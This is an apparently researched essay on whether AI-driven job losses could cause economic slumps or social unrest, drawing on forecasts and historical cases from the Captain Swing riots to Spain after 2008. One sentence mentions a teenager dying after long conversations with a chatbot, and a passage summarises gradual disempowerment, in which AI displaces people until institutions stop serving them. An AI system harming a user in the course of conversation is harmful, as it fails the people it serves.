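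Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief* that AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. That would be about 16 million US jobs, the top of McKinsey's range. This severe forecast is consistent with his expectation of modest gains from AI, because in his work with Restrepo, automation harms workers most when it raises productivity only slightly.

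### If AI could do every task

Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled what would happen to wages if AI could eventually do everything people do, according to Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough to do, and the growing stock of machines and buildings makes their remaining work more valuable. If it is fast, too many workers compete for the few tasks left.

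Once machines can do every task, their cost sets a ceiling on pay. If software can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, no employer will pay a person much more than that. A policy paper from Anthropic cites a scenario from Korinek and Suh in which output doubles while wages collapse.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) are less certain about wages. They find that full automation of production would greatly speed up growth and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. If that share fell from 60% to 6%, output would have to rise tenfold just to keep total pay the same. What happens to wages depends partly on whether land, energy and other natural resources hold back growth.

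The speed of investment can affect whether AI raises or lowers average pay, even well before full automation. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, average pay is 9.7% higher than without AI, but it is 9.2% lower if the supply of capital responds more slowly. Building data centres faster could therefore help workers on average, even though data centres also run the software that replaces some workers.

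### Could job losses cause a collapse in spending?

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published by the investment research firm CitriniResearch in February 2026, describes a scenario in which AI's success causes the economy to fail. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and US share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. The firm described it as a scenario and not a prediction, but it spread widely. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman says it may have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones share index.

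The mechanism is a loop that starts when companies replace office workers with AI and those workers spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut costs by buying more AI and dismissing more people. In one example, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year becomes an Uber driver earning $45,000, and competition from people like her lowers existing drivers' pay. Some former professionals can no longer pay their mortgages, so lenders lose money too.

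Whether total spending falls depends on who receives the money and how much of it they spend or invest. In CitriniResearch's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive half of it, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of the $30 million, or $27 million. If the recipients spend or invest only half, demand falls by $12 million. If they also spend or invest 90%, demand doesn't fall.

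Critics think the second case is much closer to the truth. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Flight's point that a collapse would require owners of capital to spend almost none of their extra income. Profits normally end up as investment, dividends or taxes, and lower prices leave customers with more to spend on other things. Krugman agrees, and says he can't think of a case in which technology caused a slump by disrupting industries.

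Krugman allows one exception, which is that people who lose from AI might cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs if the losers have large debts. He sees no evidence of this, but the scenario depends on it happening in the $13 trillion mortgage market. Well-paid professionals have been safe borrowers because their jobs were secure. Defaults would become widespread only if many of them lost most of their income within a year or two, before lenders or the government could respond.

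*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why companies might keep replacing workers with AI even if they saw a slump coming. Suppose ten identical companies sell to the same households. One replaces a worker with AI and saves $40,000 a year. The worker spends $50,000 less, but that loss is spread evenly across all ten companies, so the one that automated loses only $5,000 in sales and gains $35,000 overall. If all ten do the same, each saves $40,000 but loses $50,000 in sales. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that nobody else spends the money the worker used to earn, and that assumption is disputed.

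The early part of CitriniResearch's timeline, in which white-collar vacancies collapse in late 2026, has not come true. Openings in finance and professional services rose in October, and layoffs were close to their lowest rate on record. A slower, less dramatic outcome seems more plausible than a crash. Lichtenberg's article mentions the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when wages stagnated but spending held up well enough for output per person to grow.

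### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Nearly 2,000 people had signed within days.

The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. It does not estimate how many jobs could be lost, or when.

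The signatories would probably not have agreed on a number. The Decoder reports that they include the Nobel laureates Acemoglu, Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke. Five months earlier, Krugman had dismissed the idea of an AI-driven slump. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the economist Tyler Cowen, the historian Niall Ferguson and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also signed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, and Korinek was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. The statement is good evidence that leading economists take the possibility of large job losses seriously, but it doesn't show that most of them expect such losses.

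John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that it asks policymakers to act before they know what they are doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine, and said such steering had ruined nuclear power. Acemoglu answered this kind of criticism by saying that the industry is already steering AI towards replacing people.

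## Has mass job loss led to unrest in the past?

Mass job loss has led to riots in some places, most clearly in England in 1830, but it has more often changed how people vote or made them withdraw from public life. One of these outcomes can increase while another decreases. Unemployed people who give up on politics don't protest or riot, and a radical party can gain support for years without any street violence.

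### Luddites and threshing machines

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where stocking makers smashed knitting frames at night, and spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of troops. Knitting frames were more than 200 years old by then, and the Nottinghamshire men mostly objected to low pay and to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings. War had also cut exports and food was expensive, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about machines.

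The "Captain Swing" riots, which broke out among farm labourers in August 1830, are better evidence because researchers can compare thousands of parishes. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to identify which of 9,674 parishes had these machines, then compared where riots broke out. Between 1830 and 1832, there were riots in 26.1% of parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6% of those with none recorded.

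This comparison doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Riots can't change the soil, so if parishes with lighter soil had both more machines and more riots, the machines are a likely reason. After allowing for population and other differences, a parish with no heavy soil had 0.034 more recorded machines than one with only heavy soil, and 0.218 more riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then

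effect of one machine = 0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

Before 1830, parishes with heavy and light soil had similar amounts of unrest, which supports this reasoning.

The evidence that machines contributed to the riots is much stronger than the evidence on how much they contributed. At the estimated 6.4 riots per machine, the roughly 600 machines in the data would account for more than 3,800 riots, but there were only about 3,000. The margin of error allows for as few as 3.2 riots per machine, or about 1,900 in total. The records also miss most machines, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had appeared in an advertisement. The poor harvest of 1830 might also have hurt wheat-growing parishes most even without machines.

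The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other options. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, it was a third as strong as in the more distant half, probably because people could leave for work in town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well in the smaller samples.

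Voth told the American Economic Association that such upheavals are like wildfires, in that someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry. In 1830 the triggers included the bad harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the study, reports that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, so the riots may still have helped the labourers.

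### Resignation in Marienthal

The textile mill in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed in stages from the summer of 1929. Nearly every family lost its income from the mill within months, but nobody rioted. Two years later, three-quarters of families depended on unemployment relief, and a typical income was about a quarter of normal wages. Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to settle an argument about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary.

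In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found far more apathy than revolution. Political activity had fallen sharply, but votes had hardly changed. Their team kept records on 478 families and, according to the research blog Migrant Knowledge (2020), collected time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Library loans | 1929–1931 | −49% |
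| Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper | 1927–1930 | −60% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–1931 | −33% |
| Members of the German nationalist athletic club | 1927–1931 | −52% |
| Turnout at elections | 1929–1932 | 92% both times |
| Social Democratic share of the vote | 1929–1932 | from 80% to 79% |

Cost doesn't explain the decline. The library had stopped charging for loans, and the parties had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. The newspaper gave unemployed readers a discount, but it lost more subscribers than a lighter paper with the same politics, which cost them more than twice as much. Only seven of the 37 members of the young socialists' group were out of work.

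Some people directed their resentment at their neighbours. Reports to the authorities that people were working while claiming relief rose from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and false accusations accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Jahoda and colleagues classed 70% of families as resigned, meaning they kept their homes in order but had no plans or hopes. They classed 23% as unbroken and 7% as broken. These figures are rough, because the researchers had studied about a hundred of the neediest families closely and estimated the rest from their general impression of the village. Sixty people, most of them under 40 and probably among the most energetic, had already emigrated.

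One village also can't show what unemployment does to a whole country. Jahoda and colleagues noted that political hostility was fading in Marienthal while it was growing in Germany. Austria had a brief civil war in February 1934, though the Social Democrats who took up arms were resisting a dictatorship more than protesting about jobs.

### Who voted for the Nazis?

Mass unemployment helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, even though the unemployed were less likely than other voters to support them. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *Hard Times Return*, the number of unemployed Germans rose from 3.3 million in early 1930 to 6.1 million two years later. The Nazis' share of eligible voters rose from less than 3% in December 1924 to 31% in July 1932.

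The ballot was secret, so historians know how each district voted but not how each person did. Even where unemployment and the Nazi vote were both high, the votes might have come from shopkeepers rather than the unemployed. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, tried to work out individual votes from results and census data for 681 districts. The data for each district limit the possible answers, though these limits can be wide. In a district with 635 Nazi votes and 247 domestic workers, for example, anywhere from none to all 247 of those workers could have voted Nazi. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the most likely answer within such limits, based on differences between districts.

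King and colleagues found that the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also to the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among what they call the working poor, such as small shopkeepers, craftsmen, farmers, domestic workers and people who helped in a family business. The Depression had cut their incomes, but few were at risk of unemployment. They gained little from the welfare policies that appealed to the jobless, and they disliked Communist plans to abolish private property. The Nazis promised to protect small businesses. In Catholic areas, domestic workers tended to stay with the Catholic Centre Party, which had close ties to the Church and local welfare programmes.

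The method's estimates can't be precise, because it works out 30 unknown numbers for each district from 11 known ones. It puts Nazi support among the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment at more than 90% of eligible voters in July 1932. That is hard to believe, since about a fifth of all eligible Germans didn't vote or chose a minor party. But a separate study of spending cuts also found that the unemployed turned to the Communists, according to Naked Capitalism's *Fiscal Austerity and the Rise of the Nazis* (2020).

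Job loss can therefore also affect the politics of people who keep their jobs. A shopkeeper whose customers lose their jobs also loses income, and may blame the government or fear the party that the unemployed support. These effects would not appear in a study of displaced workers alone.

The Depression did not radicalise every country. The United States had unemployment of about 25% in 1933, and its voters replaced one mainstream party with another.

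### Chinese imports and American elections

Import competition is the closest recent parallel to sudden, local job losses caused by machines. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American factories that made similar goods shrank or closed. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (*Importing Political Polarization?*, 2020) measured how much Chinese imports had grown in the industries that employed people in each local job market. To exclude changes in what Americans wanted to buy, they isolated the growth that came from China's rising ability to export. The table compares a district more exposed to imports than three-quarters of districts with one more exposed than only a quarter.

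| Outcome | Period | Difference in the more exposed district |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Republican share of the vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 points |
| Donations from the most left-wing third of donors | 2002–2016 | +55% |
| Donations from the most right-wing third of donors | 2002–2016 | +26% |

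The estimate for vote share is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for right-wing donations is not statistically significant over this period, though those donations had risen by 2010. The 11.8-point estimate is only just significant, and its margin of error runs from almost zero to about 23 points.

Republicans could win more seats without winning more votes because their support changed differently across districts. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that Republicans gained about 3 points in closely fought districts, where rising from 49% to 52% wins a seat, and lost about 3 points in their own safe districts, where a party that falls from 65% to 62% still keeps the seat.

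Majority-white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while areas where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. Autor and colleagues call their evidence of this realignment strong but not definitive, and warn that splitting the data by race raises the risk of a chance finding.

The political effects also came late. Imports grew fastest just after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the Republicans' advantage in exposed districts did not appear until the 2010 election. The job losses were large and concentrated in particular towns, but they led to nothing like the riots of 1830. These results show polarisation rather than unrest, because electing a Republican is ordinary politics.

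### Robots and the radical right

Studies of industrial robots are more relevant to automation. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) examined 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs someone with each voter's characteristics would probably have had before robots spread, because a man who lost his factory job and now drives a van would count as unaffected if they used his current job. They combined this with how easily robots could do those jobs and how fast the voter's country adopted robots.

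People more exposed by this measure were more likely to support radical-right parties. The result held after Anelli and colleagues controlled for attitudes to immigration, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status. An earlier paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. These feelings might lead some people to vote for a radical party and others to stop voting.

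Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose out from automation tend to vote like those who lose out from trade. He is more hopeful about automation in one respect, because import competition destroyed whole industrial districts, while firms that buy robots tend to be successful and could in principle help pay to compensate those who lose out.

In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared robot use and the 2016 presidential vote across local job markets in the United States. Donald Trump did better in the places most exposed to robots, even after allowing for trade. The researchers estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not risen in the years before the election. But Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so even a small effect on voters could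 have changed the outcome.

### How long do workers earn less?

The political effects of job loss may last for years partly because the financial effects do. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms. Six years later, they still earned about 25% less than if they had kept their jobs.

The losses are much larger when the economy is weak. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up the earnings that American men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff. Men dismissed when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those dismissed when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. Widespread job loss therefore harms each worker more, because many people are looking for new jobs at the same time.

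These figures are for men who had been with their employers for at least three years, and people with less established careers recover faster. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first, but the gap had mostly closed within ten years. People who never get a first job in their chosen field might do worse if the field doesn't recover.

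Long-lasting losses don't necessarily lead to sustained protest. The Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs at different firms and at different times, so they had no shared employer to confront, and most eventually found other work.

### Does job loss raise crime?

Job loss makes some people more likely to commit crimes, but that doesn't amount to unrest. Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022) linked employment and court records in Brazil and found that mass layoffs made dismissed workers 23% more likely to commit a crime. If ten in every 1,000 would otherwise have done so, the number would rise to about 12. Unemployment insurance offset some of this effect while the payments lasted.

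Raphael and Winter-Ebmer (2001) found in US state data that higher unemployment raised property crime, but the evidence for violent crime was much weaker. Other influences can outweigh this effect. US unemployment rose from 5% to 10% between late 2007 and late 2009, yet recorded crime fell.

More crime could still weaken trust in institutions, but the evidence on individual crimes can't be used to predict riots.

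### Do countries with more unemployment have more unrest?

Comparisons between countries give mixed results. Azeng and Yogo (2013) studied 24 developing countries from 1980 to 2010 and found that political instability was more likely where youth unemployment was higher, but only in countries with high inequality and corruption. Young people may be more willing to protest because they have fewer family responsibilities and more years of poor prospects ahead. But a government that manages the economy badly might also provoke protests for other reasons, and instability discourages employers from hiring.

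*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2011) found that districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines with more unemployment had fewer attacks on the government and its allies. One possible reason is that poor people are more willing to sell information about insurgents. Insurgency is very different from a strike or a march, but the result counts against the simple idea that unemployed young men turn to violence.

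All such research has to measure unrest, which is difficult. *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used index built by economists at the International Monetary Fund. The index covers 130 countries since 1985 and is based on the number of articles each month in major English-language newspapers that mention a country together with words such as "protest" or "riot". Sharp rises in the count match known episodes of unrest well.

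The index is good at dating large outbreaks but much worse at detecting the small strikes or protests that happen every week. A march of 5,000 people might make the foreign news in one country and not in another, so the index is also more reliable for comparing one country over time than for ranking countries. It doesn't record who took part or whether they had lost their jobs.

Unemployment is also a poor guide to when unrest will start, because it changes slowly. Tunisia's youth unemployment rate was about 30% in 2010, and it had been high for years before the uprising that December. Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021), also at the IMF, used more than 340 economic, social and political indicators to forecast unrest a year ahead, and their forecasts were right about two-thirds of the time. The most useful predictors included recent unrest, food prices and mobile phone use.

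### When did job loss lead to collective action?

Workers have been most likely to act together when they faced a sudden loss, had few other ways to earn a living and still had some bargaining power. The farm labourers of 1830 fit this pattern well. A machine could eliminate much of their winter income, and those far from a manufacturing town had little other work. They also had a visible target, and they kept some bargaining power because farmers still needed them for the harvest.

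The British miners' strike of 1984–85 shows that timing matters, because the miners were trying to stop job losses that had mostly not happened yet. The state coal board announced that it would close about 20 pits and cut some 20,000 jobs, and most of the country's miners walked out. They had a strong union and a single employer. The strike lasted a year, and the police made more than 11,000 arrests. After the miners lost, many more pits closed, but there was no second strike on that scale.

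Marienthal had several of the same features. The job losses were sudden and affected almost everyone, there was little other work nearby, and the village had been full of political clubs. But by the time the researchers arrived, the mill had closed and workmen were demolishing it, so a strike would have had no effect. Most families relied on relief payments that the authorities could stop.

*Economic Grievances and Political Protest* (Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues, 2019) found in European survey data that people whose economic prospects were getting worse became more politically active, while those who had long been disadvantaged were less active. This could explain why people sometimes fight a loss when they first face it but often don't once they have lived with it for years. Protest may therefore be most likely while unemployment is still rising, and among people who have not lost their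 jobs.

None of these conditions guarantees unrest. American factory towns suffered sudden, concentrated losses after 2001, and their residents mostly responded through elections. They could vote, claim benefits and move elsewhere, whereas almost no English farm labourer could vote in 1830.

### Spain and Ireland after 2008

Spain is often cited as a country that stayed calm despite extreme unemployment. Its unemployment rate rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013, and the rate for people under 25 passed 55%. There was no insurrection, and recorded crime fell. Many of the unemployed lived with their parents or on their parents' pensions, claimed benefits, did casual work or emigrated.

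There was little violence in Spain, but many people protested. On May 15, 2011, protesters began to occupy city squares in what became known as the *indignados* movement. A poll for the state broadcaster suggested that at least 6 million of Spain's 47 million people had taken part in some way. Unions held one general strike in 2010 and two in 2012, and activists blocked evictions. People were angry about spending cuts, bank rescues and corruption as well as unemployment, so it is hard to say how large the protests would have been without the job losses.

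Support for the two main parties also fell, from 84% of the vote in 2008 to 51% in December 2015. Podemos, a left-wing party that grew partly out of the protests, won 21% in the 2015 election, less than two years after it was founded. The institutions of government survived, but the established parties' loss of support was a clear case of political instability.

Ireland was much quieter at first. Unemployment rose from about 5% to 15%, and many young people emigrated. At the 2011 election, support for Fianna Fáil, which had led the government for most of the previous 80 years, fell from 42% to 17%. The largest street protests, against a new charge for household water, came only in late 2014, when unemployment was already falling.

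Some of the most violent protests in Spain were about threatened job losses. In the summer of 2012, the government cut coal subsidies, and miners in the north blocked roads and fired home-made rockets at the police. There were only about 8,000 miners, compared with more than 5 million unemployed Spaniards, and most of the miners still had jobs to defend.

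## Would job loss from AI threaten social order?

Very large job losses would probably make politics more volatile, but the arguments that they would destroy social order rely on steps that have little evidence behind them. Suppose the extreme scenario for 2030 comes true and US unemployment reaches about 12%. That would be slightly worse than after the 2008 financial crisis and much better than in 1933, and American democracy survived both. But unlike most jobs lost in a recession, jobs lost to AI may not come back, and employers and governments may no longer need people to do them.

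A warning of "societal breakdown" from Nir Bar Dea, chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, circulated in October 2026, but the firm's own wording is milder. According to its research list, *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that Bar Dea and three colleagues published in August is about the risks of "widespread societal disruption" and catastrophic safety accidents. Disruption could mean anything from a wave of strikes to a collapse, and the paper calls for policies to prevent it, so the paper is not predicting that society will break down.

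Bridgewater's other research is even less alarming. In June the firm expected a shortage of computing power and a strong economy to limit job losses this year, according to Reuters' *AI-driven labor displacement risks to remain low in near term, Bridgewater says* (2026). In a note on AI investment, Bridgewater mentions a populist backlash as a longer-term risk that could lead to tougher regulation and a 2028 US election fought partly over AI.

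### Could job loss lead to political violence?

Researchers who study terrorism have mostly asked how terrorists might use AI, but some now argue that AI could also give people a motive for violence. AI may take people's jobs, make unfair decisions about their benefits, or harm someone they love, as when a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot. In this account, the victims struggle to find anyone responsible. If software rejects a benefits claim, its designers have never heard of the claimant, and the official in charge only followed the software's advice. Courts and legislatures respond too slowly, so people conclude that they have no legal remedy, and a few attack the people or buildings they associate with AI.

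This worry is partly plausible, because losing a job often hurts people in ways that money doesn't fix. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites an experiment in a refugee camp in which work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed would have kept working for a while without pay. It also cites German research showing that long-term unemployed people become much more satisfied with life when they retire, though employed people don't. Unemployed people seem to suffer partly because they aren't doing what others expect of someone their age.

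The political reaction to AI job losses may also depend on whom voters blame. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% after financial crises. Ordinary recessions had no such effect. One explanation they offer is that voters blame financial crises on bankers and politicians. If voters come to see AI job losses as a choice made by a few rich companies, they may react more as they did to financial crises than to ordinary recessions.

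The evidence that anger would lead to violence is much weaker. Nobody has tested the full argument against representative data, and its supporters accept that grievances alone are not enough to cause violence. Hundreds of millions of people already have some reason to resent AI, but only a handful have been accused of attacking anyone over it. Even those cases provide little evidence about the effects of job loss. The man charged with throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026 had written about human extinction.

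It is also unclear what people do when they can't tell who harmed them. They might turn on whoever is most visible, such as a chief executive or a local official who approved a data centre. They might also blame themselves, their neighbours or immigrants, or they might give up, as most families in Marienthal did.

Violence by individuals can also increase without a general breakdown. If 14 million more people became unemployed, as in the extreme scenario, and one in a million of them attacked someone, there would be 14 attacks. These might frighten officials out of public life and lead to harsh new security laws, even though almost none of the 14 million would have taken part in the violence.

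### Graduates without careers

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argues that societies become unstable when too many people compete for elite positions. He calls this elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out use their education, contacts and ambition to lead discontented people against the existing order. In *End Times* (2023), Turchin notes that many revolutionary leaders trained as lawyers, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro.

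AI could create the same problem by removing posts instead of adding candidates. If 120 people compete for 100 posts, 20 miss out. If AI then cut the number of posts by 20%, to 80, the number who miss out would double to 40.

Turchin combines elite competition with two other pressures in an index of political stress:

stress = popular hardship × elite competition × weakness of the state's finances

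Because the three factors are multiplied together, moderate problems become serious when they coincide. If all three factors rise by 25%, stress nearly doubles (1.25³ = 1.95). AI could plausibly raise all three by lowering wages, closing off careers and reducing tax revenue.

In 2010 Turchin predicted that the United States and western Europe would become less stable over the following decade. Protests and riots did increase, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol. However, the prediction was vague enough to fit several rival theories, and Turchin could not have foreseen the pandemic. He also defines the elite inconsistently, sometimes as the very rich and sometimes as anyone with an advanced degree. About two-thirds of Canadians aged 25 to 34 have a college or university qualification, but few of them expect to hold political power.

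Filipe Campante and Davin Chor offer a more precise version of the argument. In a 2012 article on the Arab uprisings, they point out that schooling had expanded very quickly in countries such as Egypt and Tunisia, but the supply of good jobs for educated people had not. In a later paper, they used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their lives and politics, to predict each person's income from education and other characteristics. Educated people who earned less than predicted were more likely to have joined protests.

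Campante and Chor think the value of people's time explains this better than anger alone. Organising a protest takes skills that employers also pay for, such as writing and persuading. A graduate who could earn $40 an hour using those skills gives up more income for an evening of political work than one who could earn only $15 an hour in a café. If employers start paying less for her skills, she gives up less by spending time on politics. The 13% fall in initial earnings among US graduates of the majors most exposed to AI would reduce that lost income at least slightly.

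The theory is better at explaining who might protest than when or where. Graduates in Morocco and Jordan had similar troubles in 2011, but neither country had a revolution. Many of the protesters in Egypt and Tunisia were not frustrated graduates. Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur (2015) found in survey data that Egypt's protesters were disproportionately middle-class and often middle-aged, while Tunisia's came from a wider range of classes. Mohamed Bouazizi, whose suicide set off the Tunisian uprising, was a street vendor who had not finished school.

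There is better evidence that blocked careers push small numbers of people towards extremism. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) that engineers were heavily over-represented among Islamist extremists from the Muslim world. Engineering was a prestigious degree there, but in many countries it led to few good jobs. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find work, they were far less over-represented. Gambetta and Hertog think personality also played a part, since engineers are common among far-right extremists in the West too.

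Most graduates who miss out on careers in the United States still find some work, and they can vote, change occupation or move, whereas the governments that fell in 2011 gave people few peaceful ways to remove them. Large losses among established professionals would be a harsher test of the theory. A 45-year-old accountant has more to lose than a new graduate and fewer years to start again, but is probably also less willing to risk arrest.

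### Would workers still have bargaining power?

Workers whose employers need them can make demands by refusing to work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could take away this power. They compare the situation to the "resource curse", the idea that governments with large oil revenues neglect their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. If AI does most of the work, employers no longer need staff, and the state can collect its revenue from a few companies. Employers and the state then have less reason to invest in people's education and health, or to listen to them.

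Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument, which they call gradual disempowerment. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI replaces people in the economy, in culture and finally in government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that AI concentrates capital in the technology sector, which gives that sector a stronger interest in controlling its regulators.

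For example, workers would lose power in a strike if AI could do much of their work. Suppose a strike by all of a company's staff once cost it $1 million a day. If AI keeps four-fifths of the work going, the strike costs only $200,000 a day, and the company can hold out five times as long for the same loss.

This argument is as good a reason to expect quiet neglect as to expect upheaval, though it is often used to support the latter. People need both a reason to revolt and some chance of success. AI would give them more reason but weaken their main peaceful means of applying pressure, and it could also make repression easier. Governments have usually needed large numbers of soldiers and police to suppress an uprising, and these people sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Using surveillance software and armed drones instead would avoid that risk. The result could be a country with mass unemployment,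 little political influence for ordinary people and hardly any unrest.

Timing may decide which of these happens. Workers have the most power before AI can replace them, so those who see the losses coming have a reason to act early, as the British miners did. If they fail, later protests will have less effect. On this view, the risk of unrest is greatest while AI is still replacing workers, and calm afterwards could mean that workers have lost.

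Workers could keep a great deal of power even if few of them remained, because the fifth of the work still done by people might include a step that the rest depends on. For example, the electricians who maintain a data centre might have more leverage than thousands of clerks ever did, though they might not use it to help the clerks.

People who don't work can also have political influence. Retired people can't strike and pay little in payroll tax, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. But Dynan and colleagues note that Americans see these pensions as something retired people earned by working. People who have never had a career might get less sympathy.

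The comparison with oil also gives less cause for alarm than it might seem to. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil had generally made them less democratic. Even autocratic oil states sometimes make concessions when their citizens threaten their rule. During the Arab uprisings, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, wages and benefits. But in neighbouring Bahrain the government crushed the protests with the help of Saudi troops, and in Libya, another oil state, a revolt and foreign air strikes brought the government down.

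Revolts can also give people with neither votes nor money some influence over politics. Aidt and Franck (2015) found that English constituencies close to the Captain Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of electoral reform in 1831. This helped the Great Reform Act to pass the following year, although the farm labourers who had rioted still didn't get the vote.

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. In the scenarios he examines, each change reinforces the one before, and nobody organises to resist. He argues that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that people will lose power without noticing. If he is right, unrest is more likely, but his argument doesn't show that the people who resist would win.

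An economy rich enough to replace most workers could also afford to support them. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually. In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI adds about 32% to output, or roughly $10 trillion a year at the economy's current size. Whether ordinary people could get a share of that money would depend on how much power they still had. Trammell and Patel, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, think people would lose that power along with their economic role unless they owned some of the capital.

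### Could governments still pay for public services?

Governments tax wages more heavily than most income from capital, so replacing workers with software could reduce tax revenue just as more people need help. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists shrinking tax bases, lower living standards and less power for citizens among AI's main economic risks.

Dynan and colleagues put the average federal tax rate on high-income households at 25.9%. They estimate a rate of only 15% on the extra capital income that AI generates, because new equipment is lightly taxed, investors can postpone tax on capital gains and some people evade tax. If $100,000 of income moved from a well-paid professional to the owners of an AI company, federal revenue from it would fall from $25,900 to $15,000. The owners would have to receive about $173,000 in extra income to generate the original $25,900 in tax.

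If AI reduced tax revenue, governments might cut public services, and those cuts could plausibly lead to unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found that spending cuts led to more demonstrations, riots and strikes, while tax rises had little effect. If they are right, a government that lost revenue to AI could lower the risk of unrest by raising other taxes instead of cutting services.

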